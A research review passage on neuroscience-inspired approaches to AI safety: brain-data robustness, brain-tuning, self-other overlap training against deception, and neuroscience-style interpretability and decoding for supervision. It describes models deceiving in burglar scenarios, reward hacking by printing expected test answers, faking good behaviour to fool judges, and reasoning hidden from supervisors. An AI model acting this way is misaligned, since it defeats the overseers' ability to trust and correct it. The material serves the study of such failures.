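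Real reward systems are more complicated than these equations. People have many drives, which fade when satisfied and change over a lifetime, and there is more than one kind of dopamine signal. Inverse reinforcement learning works only for problems with a small number of possible situations. Mineault and colleagues call the approach promising but challenging, and put the difficulty of identifying a unique loss function first among the obstacles.

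This chapter summarises Byrnes's project but does not evaluate it separately, because it overlaps with other proposals. This is a pity, since his approach avoids some of the ambiguity by starting from innate circuits rather than adult behaviour. Researchers can switch such circuits on and off in animals, which gives better evidence of what the circuits do than observation alone.

### Later programmes

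In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (December 2025), Rao, Sathish and colleagues say they think brains have three things that LLMs lack: actions closely tied to a model of the world, compositional structure (building complex ideas and plans out of reusable parts), and episodic memory (memory for particular events). They expect adding these to make AI safer, easier to interpret and more energy-efficient.

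Their design separates a world model, which predicts what will happen next, from a policy, which chooses what to do:

next state = f(state, action)

action = π(state).

The policy sends the world model a copy of each action, as the brain's movement areas do, so that the world model can learn what the action causes. An LLM, by contrast, can write that an avocado is soft without ever having squeezed one. Rao and colleagues think a system that learned by acting could detect when its predictions violated basic physics and reject them as hallucinations.

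This mechanism is definite, but it mainly addresses mistakes about the world and does much less about goals. Rao and colleagues partly blame reward hacking on the lack of a grounded world model, yet a program that recognises its tests and prints the expected answers already has an accurate model of its situation. Separating the world model from the policy might still help if supervisors could read the world model's predictions, because they could then stop the policy from carrying out a harmful action. Some of the other evidence for the design is outdated, including the poor performance of reasoning models on ARC-AGI-2.

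In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) report on an August 2025 workshop that covered embodiment, language, robotics, learning and neuromorphic engineering (building hardware that computes more like neurons). They mainly promise broader abilities and greater efficiency. They raise safety mostly through open questions, such as how to design certifiably safe robots and how research on human biases might help with alignment. They also suggest giving machines something like pain and pleasure as a basis for artificial emotions, in order to improve the machines' thinking. Byrnes, by contrast, wants social feelings that would make a machine care about people.

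A paper from April on the same workshop, also called *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), lists three gaps in current AI: it can't interact with the physical world, it learns in ways that make it brittle, and it uses too much energy and data. Fixing brittleness would improve safety as well as capability, but the other two gaps concern capability and efficiency. On safety, the paper warns that systems that keep learning would be hard to certify and regulate. Continual learning is one of the abilities NeuroAI researchers most want to add, and adding it would make the safety problem harder.

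The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on new technologies, focuses its call for proposals on safety. It invites work on training AI with brain data, on "lo-fi" brain emulations that imitate how people think without copying every detail, and on systems that implement functions such as empathy. It would also fund brain-computer interfaces, in the hope that people with enhanced abilities could keep control of advanced AI. Of these, only empathy is itself a motive that might restrain an AI, and nobody yet knows which mechanism to copy.

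The Foresight Institute describes a project that would measure how every neuron in *C. elegans* responds to its inputs. This is close to the small-organism test that biophysical modelling needs. The project's connection to AI safety is much less direct, since it depends on the idea that understanding how a worm's neurons compute will help people build more controllable AI.

### Tests the programmes could fail

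The roadmap sets several targets specific enough that failure to meet them would be clear. Its benchmark for sensory twins is to predict 80% of the predictable variation in neurons' responses, and it estimates that brain recordings start to compete with ordinary behavioural data at about 10 bits a second. Mineault and colleagues also recommended attempting the embodied Turing test and simulating the whole mouse cortex with simple neurons over the following seven years.

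These targets measure progress in neuroscience. Meeting them would help show that researchers can find out how the brain does something, which is one of the conditions a design based on the brain has to meet. It would not show that the human property is worth having in a machine, that it carries over to an AI, or that the resulting AI does less harm. The Foresight Institute asks applicants for a "clear path" to safer systems, which is a looser requirement than asking them to name a result that would prove them wrong.

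A better test would not be hard to design. Researchers could train two equally capable agents, one with a reward function or architecture taken from the brain and one without, and give both chances to cheat when nobody seemed to be watching. If the brain-inspired agent cheated as often as the other, the proposal would have failed, at least in that form. Some ideas can already be tested. For example, programmers can write a reward that shrinks as an agent gets more of whatever is being rewarded, and see whether the agent behaves less recklessly. Rao and colleagues' proposal would fail a similar test if a model with a separate policy hallucinated as often as an ordinary model of the same size.

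For digital twins, biophysical models or new cognitive architectures to help, developers would also have to choose them over LLMs. Even a perfectly safe simulated person would do little good if companies kept deploying something cheaper and more capable.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) offers some evidence of how other safety researchers view the programmes. It came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neuroscience does not appear in its table of contents, executive summary, or policy priorities on misuse, child safety, mental health, AI agents and open-weight models.

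This omission is not a judgement against the field, because the document groups research by purpose. A method of inspecting AI models that came from neuroscience would count as a way of checking whether a system works as intended. But the priorities in those parts mostly concern AI systems already in use. They include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to verify oversight that developers have handed to other AIs. Simulated brains would not help with either problem any time soon.

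The Singapore AI Safety Institute also calls for ways to measure sycophancy, such as when a model affirms a user's harmful beliefs. It wants trials of how AI affects people's mental health, with a gradual release like that of a new drug. Psychology has more to offer here because psychologists already know how to run studies of this kind.

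## What brain data and brain-inspired training have changed in AI models

Several teams have used brain data or people's judgements to modify AI models and measured what changed. Most of these experiments are small, and what they show about the usefulness of neuroscience depends on what the modified model is compared with. If a network improves after training on brain recordings, the recordings may be responsible, or almost any extra constraint might have helped as much.

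### Making vision harder to fool

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. In one illustration from the 2024 NeuroAI roadmap, an invisible change to a photograph of a chihuahua leads a standard network to label it a microwave, with high confidence. The attacker looks for a change δ that will

maximise loss(f(x + δ), y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

where x is the picture, y its correct label, f the network, and ε the most that any one value in the picture may change.

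Tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. If the network's score for "microwave" were a weighted sum w·x, an attacker could shift every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, adding ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, so the total can be large even if each change is invisible. Real networks are more complicated, so attackers usually take many small steps and recalculate the best direction after each.

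The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. This requires no neuroscience, but it takes a lot of computing power. According to the roadmap, the most robust networks on two standard sets of small pictures needed about as much as GPT-3.5, and they still lagged behind people.

Since people aren't fooled so easily, neuroscientists tried training networks to classify pictures and resemble a brain at the same time:

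total loss = classification loss + λ × mismatch with the brain,

where λ sets how much the brain counts. In 2019 Li and colleagues used the responses of about 8,000 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, in mice. They trained a network to treat two pictures as similar when the mouse neurons did. In 2020 Dapello and colleagues took a different route and put a fixed block of filters, modelled on the V1 of macaques, at the front of existing networks. Other teams followed with their own recordings.

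| Brain data | Network | Test | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 mouse V1 neurons (Li and colleagues) | ResNet-18 | Random noise | 22.5% |
| 102 macaque V1 neurons (Dapello and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | Strong adversarial attack | 37.1% |
| 458 macaque V1 neurons | VGG-19 | Corrupted pictures | 9.0% |
| 188 neurons from a later visual area in macaques | CORnet-S | Weak adversarial attack | 20.9% |

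These networks are small by current standards; ResNet-50, for example, has about 25 million weights. A bigger problem is that each gain is measured against an ordinary network with no defence, whereas a developer who wants a robust network would be choosing between brain data and adversarial training. Dapello and colleagues' block also adds random noise, as real neurons do, and engineers can add noise to a network without recordings from monkeys' brains.

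To make the fairer comparison, the roadmap team ran simulations in which a robust "teacher" network, produced by adversarial training, stood in for the brain. They then trained "student" networks on simplified images of handwritten digits. With the smallest amount of data, students that learned only the teacher's labels classified 45% of attacked images correctly. Students that also learned which inputs the teacher treated as similar reached 62%, although their training included no attacked images. Adversarial training alone reached 68%, and combining it with similarity matching added at most about one percentage point.

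A one-point gain has some value, because the team estimates that achieving it through adversarial training alone could take about twice the computing power. But the conditions were very favourable, because the teacher was an artificial network whose activity the researchers could read perfectly and as often as they liked. When they repeated the experiment with small photographs and added noise to the readings, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared.

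### How much recording a digital twin needs

Neural recordings are noisy. This is one reason to build a sensory digital twin, a network that predicts how an animal's sensory neurons respond to any picture or sound. A trained twin can give clean predictions for as many pictures as researchers like, including ones the animal never saw. Li and colleagues used a predictive model this way to remove noise from their mouse data.

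A typical twin has two parts. A shared "core" turns the picture into a list of useful features, and a separate "readout" for each neuron weighs those features to predict its activity. The roadmap team combined results from ten studies and found that accuracy followed an S-shaped curve:

share of predictable variation explained = σ(a log t + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Here t is the recording time, and a and c are constants fitted to the data. The team extended these curves to estimate that explaining 80% of the predictable variation would take about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4, a later visual area. The usual probes allow about three to four hours of recording in a single session, so one session could be enough for macaque V1, but macaque V4 would need recordings over several days.

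Those times are for individual neurons. For robustness, researchers mainly want the core, because it captures how a whole brain area processes pictures, but the core needs far more data. In the roadmap's fit to one set of mouse recordings, the slope a was 1.13 for readouts and 0.15 for the core. An improvement that takes twice as much data for a readout would therefore take about 185 times as much for the core (2^(1.13/0.15)). Researchers can pool data for the core across animals. With a core trained on eight mice and about 66,000 neurons, 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse gave the same accuracy as 76 minutes without that core.

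The estimates also come mostly from natural photographs, with test pictures much like the training ones. A twin could predict responses to such pictures very well and still be easy to fool. In 2024 the roadmap team knew of nobody who had trained a network only to imitate neural data at scale and then attacked it, and they considered the lack of recordings of neurons responding to adversarial pictures an important gap. So brain data have made some networks more robust, but there is little evidence yet that they do much that adversarial training can't.

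### Asking people instead of recording them

It is usually cheaper to ask people what they see than to record from their brains. A common method is the odd-one-out task, in which someone sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong. If sᵢⱼ is how similar a model considers pictures i and j, researchers can assume that

P(k is the odd one out) = e^sᵢⱼ / (e^sᵢⱼ + e^sᵢₖ + e^sⱼₖ),

and adjust the model until these probabilities fit people's choices. If a model gives a dog and a wolf a similarity of 3, and gives each of them a similarity of 1 to a lorry, it predicts that people will pick the lorry about 79% of the time.

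Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues scaled this up in a 2025 *Nature* paper. They adjusted a large vision model to fit human odd-one-out choices and used it to generate judgements about many more pictures than people had rated. They then trained other vision models on these artificial judgements. After this training, the models matched human judgements more closely than before. They also tended to learn new categories better from a few examples and perform better on unfamiliar kinds of picture.

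Here the human data plausibly supplied information that ordinary labels leave out. A label identifies a picture as showing a dog, but doesn't indicate that a dog is more like a wolf than like a lorry. Linsley and colleagues similarly added information with maps of the parts of a picture that people find useful, which made networks' responses to adversarial attacks more human. Neither method needs brain recordings. Both could help an AI system interpret an unusual situation as its users would, but they don't determine what the system will try to do about it.

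### Brain-tuning language models

Brain-tuning trains a language model further to predict recordings of people's brains as they read or listen. Researchers attach an output layer that turns the model's internal activity into a predicted scan, then adjust the model to improve the prediction. Omer Moussa and colleagues did this with a speech model in 2025 and found that the model got better at tasks that depend on meaning.

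For *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, the March 2026 study that trained BERT away from similarity to the brain, Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva also ran the experiment on GPT-2 small and on Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. They used scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time, and of six people reading stories from a radio programme. Their training loss was

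L = 0.1 × L(text) + 10 × L(brain),

where L(text) penalises poor prediction of the text and L(brain) penalises poor prediction of the scans. To push a model away from the brain, they reversed the sign of the correction that the output layer sends back. The output layer still learned to predict the scans as well as it could, while the rest of the model learned to make that harder.

The control models went through the same procedure with the scans in shuffled order, so the scans no longer matched the words. Merlin and Toneva kept only pairs of models that predicted text about equally well but differed in how well they matched the brain. They then used more than 200 datasets to test how much each model's internal activity revealed about grammar, meaning and other features of language.

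Averaged over the three models and two sets of scans, the controls won significantly more often than the models trained away from the brain. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed statistical significance with the *Harry Potter* scans (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the model's match to the brain. The main measure is how often one model beat the other, so it doesn't show the size of the difference.

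This is good evidence that language models and brains share information that matters for language, but weaker evidence that brain data contains anything useful that other data lacks. A scan of someone reading reflects the words on the page, so a model that discards whatever predicts the scan will probably discard some grammar and meaning too. Training a model so that it can't be used to predict a French translation of the text might do similar damage.

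Merlin and Toneva also trained models to match brain scans more closely, and these models outperformed the shuffled controls in all six combinations of model and scans. But the controls were trained in the reverse direction as well as on shuffled scans, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using real scans. The brain-tuned models also did significantly better overall than the original models in four of the six combinations, but only the brain-tuned models had received extra training on the stories. A fairer control would be a model trained in the normal direction on shuffled scans.

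Even if that control confirmed the benefit, it would be a benefit to linguistic skill, because the tests covered things like whether a verb agrees with its subject. A model could improve on all of them without becoming more honest, so the results would not support some researchers' hope that more brain-like representations will make language models safer.

### Training a model to treat others like itself

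Self-other overlap training more directly targets how a model treats people. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people who have performed extreme acts of altruism represent their own distress and other people's more similarly in the anterior insula, a brain region involved in empathy. People with psychopathic traits show less overlap in their responses to pain. The team, at the company AE Studio, reasoned that an AI might deceive people less if it represented them more as it represents itself.

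They gave language models pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one version the model itself plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans to steal the object and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. Training then reduced the difference between the model's internal activity on the two prompts, measured at one layer:

loss = average of (a(self) − a(other))²,

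where a(self) and a(other) are the activity of the same unit on the two prompts. The whole procedure took about 65 minutes on a single graphics processor for three models with five runs each.

In the main test, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. It knows which room holds an expensive object and wants to steal it. When Bob asks where the object is, pointing him to the other room counts as deception. The two extra tests used related stories about a treasure hunt and an escape room. Before training, all three models deceived almost every time in these extra tests.

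| Deceptive answers | Mistral (7 billion parameters) | Gemma (27 billion) | CalmeRys (78 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| When asked to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| After training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| Treasure hunt, after training | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Escape room, after training | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |

These effects are large, and the models lost little conversational ability. On MT-Bench, a general test of conversation scored out of ten, Mistral's score hardly changed and CalmeRys's fell from 8.96 to 8.5. The figures for Mistral, the smallest model, are less consistent. The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9%, and that starting rate differs by more than 20 points from the one in the other version.

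The models may have learned something simpler than honesty, though. A thief choosing a room for himself would choose the one with the expensive object. A model that treats a question about Bob as a question about itself will name the same room, which the test counts as honest. A better test would have Bob ask for the cheap object. An honest model would then send him to the room with that object, while a model that had confused Bob with itself might still name the room with the expensive one.

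Carauleanu and colleagues checked whether the models could still tell themselves apart from Bob by asking where Bob would think an object was. Two models stayed at 100%, and CalmeRys fell to 95.2%. These results rule out the models completely confusing themselves with Bob, but they don't show that the models would answer honestly when Bob wanted something different.

It is also uncertain whether greater overlap caused the improvement. In Gemma, the usual measure of overlap didn't change after training, although deception fell by about 90 points. Carauleanu and colleagues then measured a different set of layers and found that overlap had increased there. They compared the method only with the untrained model and with asking the model to be honest, so the results don't show whether training on honest answers would have worked as well. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language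 Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning over whole conversations to reduce deception, a more conventional approach that would make a useful comparison.

The team also tried their method on a simple game, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent follows it. The researchers first rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the wrong landmark. They then trained it to have the same internal activity whether or not the red agent was nearby. Although the reward for deception was still in force, the blue agent then behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. But an agent trained this way has mostly learned to ignore others, and in this game, ignoring the red agent and going straight to the goal happens to look honest.

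### Would the overlap last?

One critic thinks a version of this problem makes the whole proposal unworkable. If you ask an AI to make you a sandwich, you don't want it to make one for itself. An AI constantly has to keep its own wants separate from other people's to do useful work, so the training has to blur the difference when the AI is tempted to lie and preserve it almost everywhere else. Carauleanu and colleagues addressed this in the game by penalizing the agent for departing from its earlier movements, and they expect larger experiments on language models to need something similar.

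Another objection is that a system which keeps learning from reward would unlearn the overlap. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 10 from eating a cookie and, because of the overlap, expects a reward of 2 when Joe is about to eat one. Joe eats it and the AI gets nothing. The ordinary learning rule then corrects the forecast V:

V ← V + α(r − V).

With a reward r of 0 and a learning rate α of one half, the forecast falls from 2 to 1, then to 0.5, and soon the AI places no value on Joe getting his cookie. A proponent replied that people don't completely lose their empathy this way, and suggested that their attitude to risk might preserve it when little is at stake. The critic was unconvinced and proposed instead that the brain has special mechanisms that protect the overlap, which researchers should identify. The proponent agreed that such mechanisms probably exist and are worth looking for. This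 seems right, so the method currently uses a correlate of empathy from neuroscience but lacks the part that makes empathy last.

Defenders also value the method because it acts on a model's internal activity rather than its answers. An AI that had learned to fake good behaviour could satisfy a judge who sees only what it says, but it might find this training harder to fool. Critics reply that an AI able to reflect on its own habits could decide to undo them, however it acquired them. That argument applies to almost any training method, so it is a poor reason to reject this one. A more practical test, which Carauleanu and colleagues list as future work, would be to train a model to hide a bad intention over a long period and see whether the overlap training removes it.

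### Mirror-like neurons in a small game

Mirror neurons are cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another animal do the same thing. Some neuroscientists think they contribute to empathy, though their role is disputed. In a master's dissertation, *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for something similar in artificial networks with 5 to 50 units per hidden layer. The networks learned to choose Frog's moves in a game where Frog and Toad can proceed only if neither runs out of energy. Frog can give up one unit of energy to give Toad two.

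Wyrick scored each unit by how much more active it became when either animal was in distress:

score = min(increase when Frog is in distress, increase when Toad is in distress).

A unit scores well only if it responds to both animals, because the score takes the smaller number. One network with two hidden layers of 17 units chose the right move 92% of the time. Four units in its first layer passed this test.

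That result is unsurprising because the game represents distress with the number 9, whichever animal is affected, so a unit that only detects 9s will look like a mirror neuron. Wyrick regards the shared code as a useful kind of uncertainty about who is who, but it also means the network didn't have to learn any resemblance between Frog's distress and Toad's.

The connections fit poorly with the hope of built-in empathy. The second-layer unit that took nearly all its positive input from the mirror-like units mainly made Frog leap ahead, which Wyrick interprets as self-preservation. One unit that led Frog to help had no mirror-like input and responded to signals specific to Toad. Another combined mirror-like and Toad-specific input, and Wyrick considers it a simple analogue of empathy. A more direct test of whether the mirror-like units matter would be to switch them off and count how often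 Frog still helped.

In the training run that Wyrick plots, the mirror-like pattern was strongest early on and declined as the network got better at the game. This is only one small network, but the decline is what one would expect if shared representations are a convenient first approximation that further training replaces with more precise ones. The network also had no reason of its own to help Toad, because it learned when to help from about six million positions that a program had labelled with the best move.

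## Using the methods of neuroscience to look inside AI models

Wyrick's search for mirror-like units borrowed a method from neuroscience as well as an idea. Neuroscientists discovered mirror neurons by recording single cells in monkeys, and Wyrick compared the activity of artificial units in much the same way. The comparison would be legitimate even if the network had nothing else in common with a monkey's brain. An electrician can find out what a fuse controls by pulling it, and neurologists have learned what brain areas do from patients who lost them, even though brains don't work like fuse boxes. These methods require only a system with parts that researchers can measure or change, and some behaviour to compare the results with.

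Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, mainly contributes to assurance. It might show why a model did something, or expose a behaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

### Recording and decoding

The simplest method is to record one unit while changing the system's input. Plotting the unit's activity against a feature of the input, such as the angle of a line, gives its tuning curve. Mineault and colleagues describe how researchers used this method on an image-recognition network. The researchers found units that seemed to respond to curves, tested them with drawn curves of different angles and tightness, and then set the weights of a similar circuit by hand. The handmade circuit reproduced the main findings, which is much better evidence that the researchers understood the original circuit than the tuning curves alone.

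To study a neuron in an LLM, researchers usually collect the passages of text that make it most active. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata, 2026) describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool suggested that the neuron also had unrelated functions. Often the neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it considered only the preceding text.

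Some information is spread over many units, and no single one reveals it. A decoder combines their activity, a, into a probability:

P(feature is present) = σ(w·a + b).

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on examples where they already know the answer. Neuroscientists use decoders to tell what an animal is seeing or about to do, and AI researchers use the same technique but call it probing.

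A newer decoder, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, doesn't need labelled examples. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) uses it to find the concepts that an LLM is poised to put into words, including some that never appear in its answer. The method calculates how small changes in a layer's activity would affect the model's later output, then averages this over many positions in many texts. The result is a fixed table that converts the layer's activity into a list of likely words. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) reports that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and its improved version of the method works mostly by discarding those positions.

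Decoding could become more important for supervision. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so supervisors who only read what a model writes may miss more. But a decoder can find information that the model never uses. Similarly, a thermometer might reveal whether a computer is running a demanding game, even though the game doesn't depend on the heat.

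### Damage and stimulation

To find out whether a part of a model matters, researchers have to change it. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) adapted a "localizer", a standard brain-imaging test in which volunteers read sentences and then lists of non-words. The areas that respond more to the sentences count as language areas. The team gave similar material to 18 LLMs and picked out the units that responded most selectively to sentences. When they switched those units off, the models got worse at language.

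*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that this doesn't show the units form a language network. The test may only have picked out neurons with unusually extreme activity, and setting a neuron to zero can disrupt the model in ways that have little to do with what the neuron normally does.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used a gentler kind of damage. They wrote pairs of problems that differed in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and replaced a neuron's activity on one problem with its activity on the other. To decide which neurons to replace, they estimated the effect of each as

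effect ≈ (a(altered) − a(original)) × ∂m/∂a,

where a is the neuron's activity and m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer for the original problem to the right answer for the altered one. If a neuron's activity rises from 2 to 5 and the slope is −0.4, replacing it should lower m by about 1.2. Backpropagation supplies all the slopes together, so the team didn't have to test each neuron separately.

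They did this for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Replacing the top 0.1% of neurons for one task lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9% on average, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5%. General damage can't easily explain such a large difference. The result was clearest for language and formal reasoning. For social reasoning, the figures were only 7.9% and 2.0%.

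Stimulation works the other way round. Researchers find a direction v in a model's activity that corresponds to some concept, and add a multiple of it as the model runs:

a → a + αv.

Mineault and colleagues give the example of Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that kept bringing conversations back to the Golden Gate Bridge. The technique used to make it can also weaken a model's tendency to flatter users or repeat common falsehoods.

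The evidence conflicts on whether damaged LLMs fail as damaged brains do, but none of these experiments requires them to. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two results on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In one, damaging different layers of models that name pictures reproduced the mixtures of errors that individual patients make. In the other, Roll and colleagues gave damaged LLMs a written aphasia test and concluded that their errors did not resemble patients' errors. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) proposes using human stroke data as an outside check on interpretability. In stroke patients, the location of the damage predicts more than 60% of the variation in the severity of chronic aphasia. But unlike the lesion method, this proposal assumes that brains and LLMs have a similar organisation.

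### What AI models allow that brains do not

Researchers with access to an LLM can read all its weights and activations. In mice, the recent record cited by Mineault and colleagues is about a million neurons recorded at once. Brains are also noisy and change with experience, so an animal never repeats a trial exactly. With an LLM, researchers can repeat the same calculations with only one number changed, so any difference in the output must come from that change. They can also copy the activity produced by one sentence into the model while it processes another, or delete a layer and put it back.

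Brains are easier to study than AI models in some ways. Neurons with similar roles tend to be near each other, whereas a unit's position within a layer of an ordinary LLM is arbitrary. Neuroscientists also have good mathematical tools for systems whose activity loops back on itself, but these tools don't fit transformers well.

### A test on a microprocessor

Complete access to a system doesn't guarantee understanding. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors to how it fetches an instruction, carries it out and stores the result. Another team had already reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors from photographs, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip and record everything in it as it started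 up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled each transistor in a simulated chip in turn and checked whether three video games still drew their first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Another 186 were necessary for just one game, so a careless researcher might conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. But each of these transistors helps with a simple operation, such as addition, that one game needs while starting and the others don't.

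The other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors had tuning curves that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the ones that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms rather like brain waves, but these rhythms were only by-products of the computation. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but they don't explain how it computes. None of the methods revealed the hierarchy that an engineering student would learn, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders work with registers to carry out instructions.

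The chip is a partly unfair test because Donkey Kong is a program stored outside the processor, so no transistor could have contained it, whereas an LLM's skills are in its weights. But an LLM's input also acts a little like a program. If an agent does something harmful because of its instructions and the notes it has written to itself, searching for the neurons responsible could be as misleading as the search for Donkey Kong transistors.

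Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more if they had isolated one computation, looked for hierarchy, and had a better theory of what to look for. Han and colleagues' pairs of problems come closer to isolating a computation than Jonas and Kording's whole games did. The better theory is the hardest of the three to apply to safety, because nobody can yet describe what deception or loyalty should look like inside a network as well as engineers can describe an adder.

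### Whether single neurons mean anything

Researchers also disagree about which parts of an LLM to study. In 2023, most thought single neurons were the wrong choice. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

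The usual explanation was superposition. A list of 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles, so a network might store more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap slightly. Researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts again. It approximates the activity as

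a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where each d is a direction that ideally stands for one concept, and nearly all the f's are zero at any moment.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to establish the old view and now thinks it was mostly a mistake. He had co-discovered a circuit in which an image network seemed to store information about cars among neurons for dogs. When he looked again, he found that nothing later in the network used that combination. He also retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its design, and at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none.

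For language models, Cammarata's evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activity and adds the result to the model's running calculation. The activity can be positive or negative, and he counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even on its most generous measure. He acknowledges that the new estimate depends on how much weak activity one ignores and on what counts as one job. Counting poles separately also raises the estimate, because a neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two successes.

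*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by examining what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap, who did this work in an Anthropic fellowship, found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. This is weaker than saying that each neuron has one meaning, since a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions.

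Other work also favours neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons gave as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders did. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a model's expert modules and raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether they would fire, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. The researchers accept that some neurons do mix unrelated things.

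A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), repeated the removal test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. So even if each neuron is easy to describe, explaining a single output may get harder as models grow.

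In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the running calculation that a transformer's layers read from and add to, where there is more need for compression, but not in the MLP neurons.

There is now good evidence that neurons are much more interpretable than researchers thought in 2023. This is weaker evidence that researchers will soon understand whole models, because Jonas and Kording's methods failed on a microprocessor even though its transistors were perfectly clean. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives a better idea of what neurons can do for safety now. Single neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that training had hidden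 in a model.

### How much interpretability owes to neuroscience

Mineault and colleagues list ten kinds of method with counterparts in both fields, and say that leading interpretability researchers have sometimes called their subject the "neuroscience of artificial neural networks". Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* introduces its results with a comparison to the problem neuroscientists face. Such parallels don't prove that one field learned from the other. For example, removing a part to see what stops working is an obvious experiment, and AI researchers would probably have thought of it without neuroscience.

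The localizer is a clearer example of borrowing from neuroscience, because AlKhamissi and colleagues took it directly from brain imaging. A researcher quoted by EPFL, the Swiss institute where some of the team worked, hadn't expected it to work so well, given that earlier ways of finding language units were far more complicated. The team also tried localizers for reasoning and social thinking, with mixed results. Sparse autoencoders draw partly on sparse coding, which Mineault and colleagues class as a machine learning method, though neuroscience often motivated work of this kind.

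In the most recent work, researchers have tended to take their questions from neuroscience but not their tools. Han and colleagues took their four domains from brain research but used backpropagation to find the neurons. Gurnee and colleagues started from global workspace theory, which holds that we are conscious of information when it becomes available to many mental processes at once. They then built a decoder that relies on complete access to the model.

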